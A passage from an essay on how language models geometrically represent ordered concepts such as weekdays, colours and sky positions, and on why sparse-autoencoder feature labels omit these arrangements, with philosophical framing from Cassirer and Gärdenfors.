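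The theorem of Karkada and colleagues suggests a reason. If similarity fades exponentially, it falls in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^2$ at short distances, so the condition fails. If we keep only the slowest waves, the curve is smooth and the condition holds. An ordered set of activations can therefore have meaningful distances in a few dimensions but not in the full space.

### Concepts as regions of similarity

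If the geometry comes from similarities in how words are used, order may not be basic to concepts. In the 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard developed methods for turning judgements of similarity into a map on which similar things lie close together. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors later based a theory of concepts on such spaces. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) explains that, in this theory, a concept is a region in a multidimensional space. Different shades, for example, occupy different regions of colour space. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) adds that the regions are convex, so anything between two members is also a member. The best examples of a concept are focal points of its region. According to *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025), the theory fits experiments on why people find some members of a category more typical than others.

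On this account, March lies between February and April because it resembles both, and the order is a by-product of these resemblances. The word counts support this account of where the order comes from, since they measure only how strongly words are associated. The plateaus that Gupta and colleagues found around each weekday also look more like regions than points on a continuous scale.

However, the counts are symmetric, so they can't determine which way the cycle runs, just as the distances on the weekday ring can't. A successor head needs that direction. Text contains it in phrases such as "from Monday to Friday", but the theorem doesn't use it.

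### Colours and the night sky

Colours are a good test because they resemble each other in several ways at once. Modell and colleagues found the names of colours on a loop that runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. They had first removed the names of colours with low saturation or high brightness, so most of the remaining variation was in hue, which is cyclic. The full range of colours also varies in saturation and brightness, and no single series includes them all, so "red" is easier to describe as a region.

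A defender of the serial view can reply that hue, saturation and brightness are each a series, so color space is a combination of three series. Gärdenfors's theory also needs such dimensions. But Shepard's methods derive the dimensions from similarities alone, so the reply doesn't show that series come first.

The spherical representation of the night sky is harder to break up in this way. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found it using prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". On a sphere, no object comes next after another. Astronomers describe positions in the sky with two series, right ascension, which is cyclic, and declination, which is linear. If the models used this description, the activations should resemble a flat chart with these two coordinates. When they fitted the chart and the sphere together, right ascension contributed nothing, while the sphere remained prominent.

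The similarity account easily explains the sphere, because objects that are close in the sky have similar positions. Word statistics might also produce it. If the co-occurrence of two objects depended only on the angle between them and fell smoothly as that angle grew, the slowest waves would be the three coordinates of a sphere. Karkada and colleagues found a comparable pattern for American states, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether it explains the sphere of sky objects.

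The sphere also depended on the task. On prompts about an object's temperature or discovery, it almost vanished from the eight largest components. Many of the models had a stronger direction that separated two classes of object, stars and constellations. The model with the weakest sphere, gpt-oss-120b, could still give coordinates accurate to within one degree for over 70 per cent of the objects when asked, so it evidently didn't need a prominent sphere to locate them.

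Cassirer's broader notion of a function can cover such cases. In the early 1920s he extended his account from number to the space and time of relativity theory, which he treated as a manifold of numbers. Every point on a unit sphere satisfies the equation $x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 1$, and a rotation can take any point on it to any other, so in this sense a star's position depends on a rule.

But this makes the view harder to test. The tetrahedron of unordered words has such rotations too, so four unrelated labels would also count as a function-concept. Colours and stars support the claim that relations can determine a concept's members, but not the narrower claim that those relations put the members in a series.

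### An order inherited from text

One objection is that a shape inherited from word statistics isn't the model's own concept. *World Properties without World Models* used fixed word vectors to reanalyse earlier studies, and its results give this objection some support. Some of those studies had tried to rule out explanations based on words alone by using controls such as comparisons with simple keyword counts, but the fixed vectors passed the same controls.

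*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) interprets similar evidence in the opposite way, as a sign that vectors for texts contain information grounded in the real world. In one collection of political speeches, an order recovered from the vectors alone closely matched the years of the speeches (rank correlation 0.87). The paper notes that changes in grammar are a possible alternative explanation and describes its checks against such explanations as preliminary.

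The two readings are partly compatible. In the northern hemisphere, people write about skiing in December because of the weather, so the statistics of text carry information about the seasons. Children also learn the months from what others say. A model can still have an order that it learned from text. The objection is sound only against the claim that the shape shows the model applies a rule.

A supporter of Cassirer can make the stronger reply that translation symmetry is an ordering rule in his sense, since it makes the relation between two months depend only on the interval between them. In the resulting geometry, the same rotation leads from each month to the next. The exceptions also fit this reading, because the curve is distorted at years such as 1914 and 1939, which have associations beyond their place in the sequence.

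Word2vec places every word, including "hammer" and "cheese", by its relations to other words, so being defined by relations doesn't distinguish a series from a class. The months form a series because they are less strongly associated the further apart they are. This gives them ordered positions with a constant step between them. But a model can have that step in its geometry without using it, as Llama-3.1-8B does when it adds 6 to 8.

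## Labels on single features and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains separate directions, and each direction gets its own label. A researcher who studies a model this way does not see the weekdays as a ring. To find where the order is lost, we can follow the ring from activations to directions, and then from directions to labels.

### How an autoencoder divides a ring

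An autoencoder could represent the seven days, evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, with two axes at right angles. Because feature strengths can't be negative, each axis would need two opposite directions, making four in total. If one of these points towards Monday, Tuesday needs a strength of 0.62 on that direction and 0.78 on another, and every day except Monday activates two directions. On average, a day activates 1.86 directions, with strengths that add up to 1.27. The autoencoder could instead use seven directions, one for each day, so that each day activates a single direction at strength 1. Both solutions reconstruct the days perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

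The same is true of a continuous ring, although the benefit soon becomes small. If each point is a sum of the two nearest of $n$ evenly spaced directions, the strengths add up on average to

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} ,$$

which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders of these three sizes on points from a circle. The total loss fell slightly as the number of directions grew and each one covered a shorter arc. They call this tiling. It can be wasteful, because directions spent on a common ring are not available for rarer features. In one of their simulations, a single common manifold absorbed most of the dictionary, and 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

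Tiling does not always occur, however. Activations vary in intensity, so the weekdays that Engels and colleagues found form something closer to a cone than a ring. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, extra directions stopped improving the autoencoders at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because the encoder turns on a direction when the activation extends far enough along it. A weak Monday and a strong Tuesday can extend equally far along Monday's direction, so no threshold separates them.

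In that case, each label would have to name a stretch of the week. The four directions would be active from Sunday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Thursday, Wednesday to Saturday and Friday to Sunday, and the overlaps between them would show much of the order of the days.

It is unclear which case is typical of language models. In some dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found 10 to 100 directions whose cosine with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens, so they were not tiling anything. This is evidence only against very fine tiling, because evenly spaced directions on a ring are not that close unless there are at least 26 of them. Many of the directions that were still active responded to single digits or letters, both of which have an order. The researchers wondered whether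 training had pushed the autoencoder towards tiling a manifold there.

### Seven labels and their cosines

In the ideal case, the dictionary has seven directions at the corners of a regular heptagon, labelled "Monday" to "Sunday" in order. The direction for Monday has a cosine of 0.62 with those for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 with those for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 with those for Thursday and Friday. To recover the cycle of days, we start at any direction, move to one of the two whose cosine with it is 0.62, and keep going without turning back. After seven steps we have visited every day and returned to the start.

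We can't recover the order of the days from the labels alone. If the model had arranged the days around the ring in a shuffled order, the seven labels would be the same, and each would still correctly predict when its feature is active. Only the cosines between the features in the dictionary would differ, so we can recover the order from them, but not which way round the week runs.

The same procedure also recovers the order of the week if each day has its own additional component, perpendicular to the ring and to the other days' components, and as long as the day's component on the ring. This halves the cosines between different days, to 0.31, −0.11 and −0.45. The procedure fails only when the separate components are so large that the remaining differences between the cosines are too small to distinguish from noise.

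A researcher could keep the labels and add the table of cosines. But the researcher would need to know which seven of perhaps 65,536 directions belong together, and the dictionary would need one clean direction for each day of the week, which actual dictionaries generally don't have.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders represent manifolds of many shapes. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few different manifolds. For example, the activation for a weather report might combine a point on the weekday ring with a point on a temperature line. They distinguish a manifold's own dimension from the dimension of the space it needs. A ring is one-dimensional because a single angle locates any point on it, but it needs a two-dimensional plane. An autoencoder can represent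 a manifold in one of three ways.

| | Directions for the whole manifold | Active at any one point | Example for the weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | no more than the dimensions of the space it needs | the same small group everywhere | two directions, both used for every day |
| Shattering | many | one or a few, different in each region | one direction for each day |
| Dilution | many | several, overlapping from region to region | twenty directions, several for each day |

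Formally, an autoencoder captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ directions, where $k$ is the dimension of the space the manifold needs, such that

$$\Big\| \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \text{ on } \mathcal{M} .$$

This is a strict standard. A ring centred on zero needs at least three directions if the strengths can't be negative, but the definition allows only two.

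They also prove a theorem about when capture should occur. Suppose that $k$ directions in the dictionary span exactly the space that the manifold needs, that the reconstruction error is small, and that the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. An idealised encoder for this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error of the same order. For a ring, the limit on the cosines is one third. Seven weekday directions exceed it, with cosines ranging from −0.90 to 0.62. Because the limit applies to the whole dictionary, even one pair of near duplicates breaks it, and the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B contain such pairs. The theorem therefore probably doesn't apply to large dictionaries as researchers train them.

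Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data whose structure they knew. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions, and made each data point by adding up points from four of them. They then trained autoencoders with 512 directions, varying the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four directions were active. With fewer, they used the same directions for unrelated manifolds, and with many more, the representation became diluted. Even at the best setting, capture can only have been approximate, because four of these manifolds together need about ten dimensions on average.

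For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for days, years, ages, temperatures, colours and several other concepts. They trained autoencoders of five common designs on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the activations. For each manifold, they picked directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The total explained kept rising well past the number of dimensions the manifold needs. None of the designs captured the manifolds compactly, and they conclude that dilution is the normal case.

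For example, most of the autoencoders had some features that were active on years with the same final digit, and others that tracked the decade. An explainer model given passages for one of the final-digit features might label it "years ending in 7". This label would be accurate, but a reader would need the other features to learn that 1987 comes between 1986 and 1988.

The weekdays gave a simpler result. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around the weekday ring and recorded which feature was strongest at each. The space divided into one region per day, as someone who trusts the seven labels would expect. This agrees with the plateaus that Gupta and colleagues found around the days.

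Bhalla and colleagues found that the feature directions in different autoencoders matched only weakly, as did the features' activity on random text. A list of labels therefore depends partly on which autoencoder a researcher uses. However, the autoencoders agreed closely on how the points of a single manifold were arranged.

### Recovering a shape from a group of features

If a manifold is spread over many features, we have to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions with high cosines, which worked for the weekday ring in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. They recorded each feature $i$ as $s_i = 1$ when active and $s_i = -1$ when not, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

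$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big) .$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together after adjusting for all the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives positive couplings within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. A large coupling of either sign is a reason to put two features in the same group.

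They compared five ways of measuring the relation between features, using the three best features each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active given that another is, but the cosines did not. The ideal heptagon shows why cosines can fail. The directions for Monday, Wednesday and Friday have pairwise cosines of −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90, so a program that looks for similar directions would rate them less alike than three unrelated features, whose cosines are close to zero. Grouping by cosine works only if enough of the days are present to form a chain of neighbours, and nine features are too few to show how often that happens in a whole dictionary.

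Co-activation couplings can show which features form a class without showing their order. If the features for the seven days of the week are equally common and never active on the same token, all 21 pairs exclude each other equally. The couplings then group the seven days together, but they don't show whether Tuesday or Thursday is next to Monday. In this case, only the features' directions contain the order.

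Bhalla and colleagues used both kinds of information. After choosing a group of features, they projected the model's activations onto the space spanned by the features' directions, and the days and colours appeared in their continuous arrangement. Three features were enough for the days because any two whose directions don't lie on one line already span the plane of the ring. Using the features' strengths as coordinates worked less well.

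In an autoencoder with 32,768 features, the search found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, none of which had been specified in advance. It also found a previously undescribed group that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. This improves on separate labels, since an explainer working feature by feature might have described each part of the scale differently. Still, Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround. The groups blur together when features respond to parts of several manifolds.

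An autoencoder whose dictionary entries are points rather than directions might avoid the problem. It reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. One such design, SpaDE, explained only about 62 per cent of the variation in Llama's activations. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that points cannot separate manifolds that occur together. If an activation combines a day and a month, each point has to represent a combination such as "Tuesday and March". Covering all the combinations takes 84 points, whereas representing the days and months separately takes only 19 directions.

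### The best case for classes

The examples so far have been concepts whose values have an order, but a defender of the class view can point to concepts like "dog" and "bird", which make up a large part of any vocabulary. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent such categories as simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and the equivalent shapes for more points). Mammal, bird, reptile and fish, for instance, would form the corners of a tetrahedron. If its sides are equal, each corner is equally far from the other three.

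They also argue that models represent hierarchy through right angles. For example, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", so making a concept more specific leaves the more general one unchanged. They tested this in Gemma on 957 concepts from WordNet. The version published a year later (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) added Llama 3 and described categories more generally as polytopes, solid shapes with flat sides.

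Critics objected that these shapes prove little. One reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the right angles and polytopes occur "practically everywhere", even where the theory does not predict them. The objection is serious because vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, and almost any few hundred points in it form a simplex. The seven weekdays form one if each has even a small component of its own. The hierarchy that Nava and Wyart derived from word counts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on right angles.

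Training alone also gives a reason to expect simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts that networks trained to sort inputs into categories end up with the categories at the corners of a simplex in their last layer, an effect called neural collapse. Predicting the next word is a similar task, and later studies found a comparable structure in language models. A simplex near the output may therefore reflect the task of choosing between words more than the concepts behind them.

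Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, makes a stronger case for classes by using formal concept analysis, the mathematical version of the class view. Each attribute $m$, such as "can fly", has a direction $\mathbf{d}_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. A thing has the attribute if its vector $\mathbf{v}$ extends past the threshold. A concept with the set of attributes $Y$ is then the region

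$$R(Y) = \{\, \mathbf{v} : \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}_m \ge \tau_m \ \text{for every } m \text{ in } Y \,\} .$$

Adding an attribute shrinks the region, just as adding a mark to a concept narrows its extension. If "bird" requires flying, then "bird of prey" requires flying and hunting, and its region lies inside the region for "bird".

To test this, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition from WordNet. GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which things have them. For each attribute, Xiong calculated the direction that best separates the things with it from those without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions identified the attributes of animals with an F1 score of 82.5 and of events with 71.5, where 100 is perfect and guessing gave 45 to 49. From the attributes alone, Xiong could also infer which concept includes which, with scores of 77.1 for animals and 68.3 for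 events, against about 50 for guessing. In one exception, plants in Mistral 7B, a simple comparison of average vectors did better, at 60.5 against 57.1.

The match with WordNet is a more important finding than Xiong's proof that thresholds of this kind always produce a lattice (an ordering of concepts from narrower to wider), because any table of yes-or-no answers produces one, even a random table.

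The operation for combining two concepts is less convincing. In formal concept analysis, the meet of "eagle" and "falcon" should contain only things that are both, and no bird is both. Xiong's method returns eagle, falcon, hawk, osprey and kestrel. These birds resemble both, so the result fits a theory of concepts based on similarity at least as well as one based on shared marks.

For many kinds, such as breeds of dog, one label per feature may still be the right description. If seven breeds have perpendicular directions, there is no order for the labels to leave out. But the labels do leave out that all seven are dogs and that some are terriers. The class view includes these relations, and Xiong's lattice represents them, so a flat list of labels is incomplete even on the class view.

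A lattice and a ring can also exist in the same place. A straight line can separate any corner of the weekday heptagon from the other six. For Monday, any threshold between 0.62 and 1 along its direction works. Seven such cuts give the seven classes, and their positions around the circle give the order.

### The argument against single labels

The case against describing a model by labelling its features one at a time has five premises:

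1. The model holds the values of a concept in an ordered arrangement.
2. An autoencoder divides this arrangement among several directions.
3. Researchers label each direction by the passages on which it is active.
4. Labels of this kind don't contain the arrangement.
5. The model uses the arrangement.

The conclusion that labels omit something we need to explain the model's behaviour depends mainly on whether they leave out how the features are arranged and whether the model uses that arrangement. Bhalla and colleagues go further and suggest that inspecting directions one by one finds no meaning or a false one. That is too strong for the weekdays, where features labelled "Thursday" and "Sundays" evidently respond to those days.

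An explainer model could label a feature "third day of the week" instead of "Wednesday". The order in that label would come from calendar information the explainer already has, so it is no evidence about the model being explained. Both labels would get the same score on the usual test because they pick out the same passages, even if the model had placed Wednesday between Saturday and Sunday. Labels for ranges are better evidence of order because they reflect the features' measured activity. For example, labels for the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would overlap, showing which ranges are neighbours.

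A more general reply is that a set of labels, together with the relations between them, may contain everything that a shape does. This is true of the ideal heptagon, since seven labels and 21 cosines fix the ring completely, apart from its rotation and direction. Accepting this reply means giving up labelling features one at a time, however, and the remaining disagreement is about how to write the relations down. We can list the 21 cosines or state the rule that the cosine for $k$ steps is $\cos(2\pi k/7)$. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the list would have 4,950 entries, while the rule for a helix would need only a few periods and sizes. The list is safer when the arrangement is irregular, as it is for the days in Llama-3.1-8B.

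In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, a 2026 study of number concepts, Hu and colleagues argue that a concept consists of relations that stay stable as the context changes. On that view, a label names a place in a structure, and its meaning is incomplete without that structure.

The strongest point in favour of labels is that researchers can test them on new passages and find them wrong. A description of a shape should have to pass a similar test, but "the days of the week form a circle" doesn't yet predict the activity of any feature. For that, we have to state where each day lies on the circle and how strongly each feature responds at each point. The description then predicts things that separate labels don't, such as which other feature will be weakly active on a passage about Monday, or where the direction for Sunday should lie given the other six.

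Such predictions can also fail. The predictions of a continuous ring failed when Gupta and colleagues tested sentences that were ambiguous between two days. Bhalla and colleagues accept a group of features as a manifold if a few components account for most of the group's activity. This tests whether the group has a simple shape, but not whether a description of that shape is correct.

The model uses the arrangement in some cases but not in others. We can change Thursday into Monday by switching off the feature labelled Thursday and switching on the one labelled Monday. If we only strengthen the Monday feature, the activation passes through the inside of the ring, at one point less than half a radius from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues think detours like this explain why steering with single features often works badly. This is a problem for the researcher, but it doesn't show that the model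 itself relies on the order.

The model relies on the geometry when counting characters, and ten separate labels for ranges of characters would not explain why a single rotation works for the whole curve. Similarly, labels such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 8" don't explain how Llama-3.1-8B adds the two numbers to get 14. For the weekday ring, the experiments show only that the model identifies the day from its position, and seven names could identify the day equally well.
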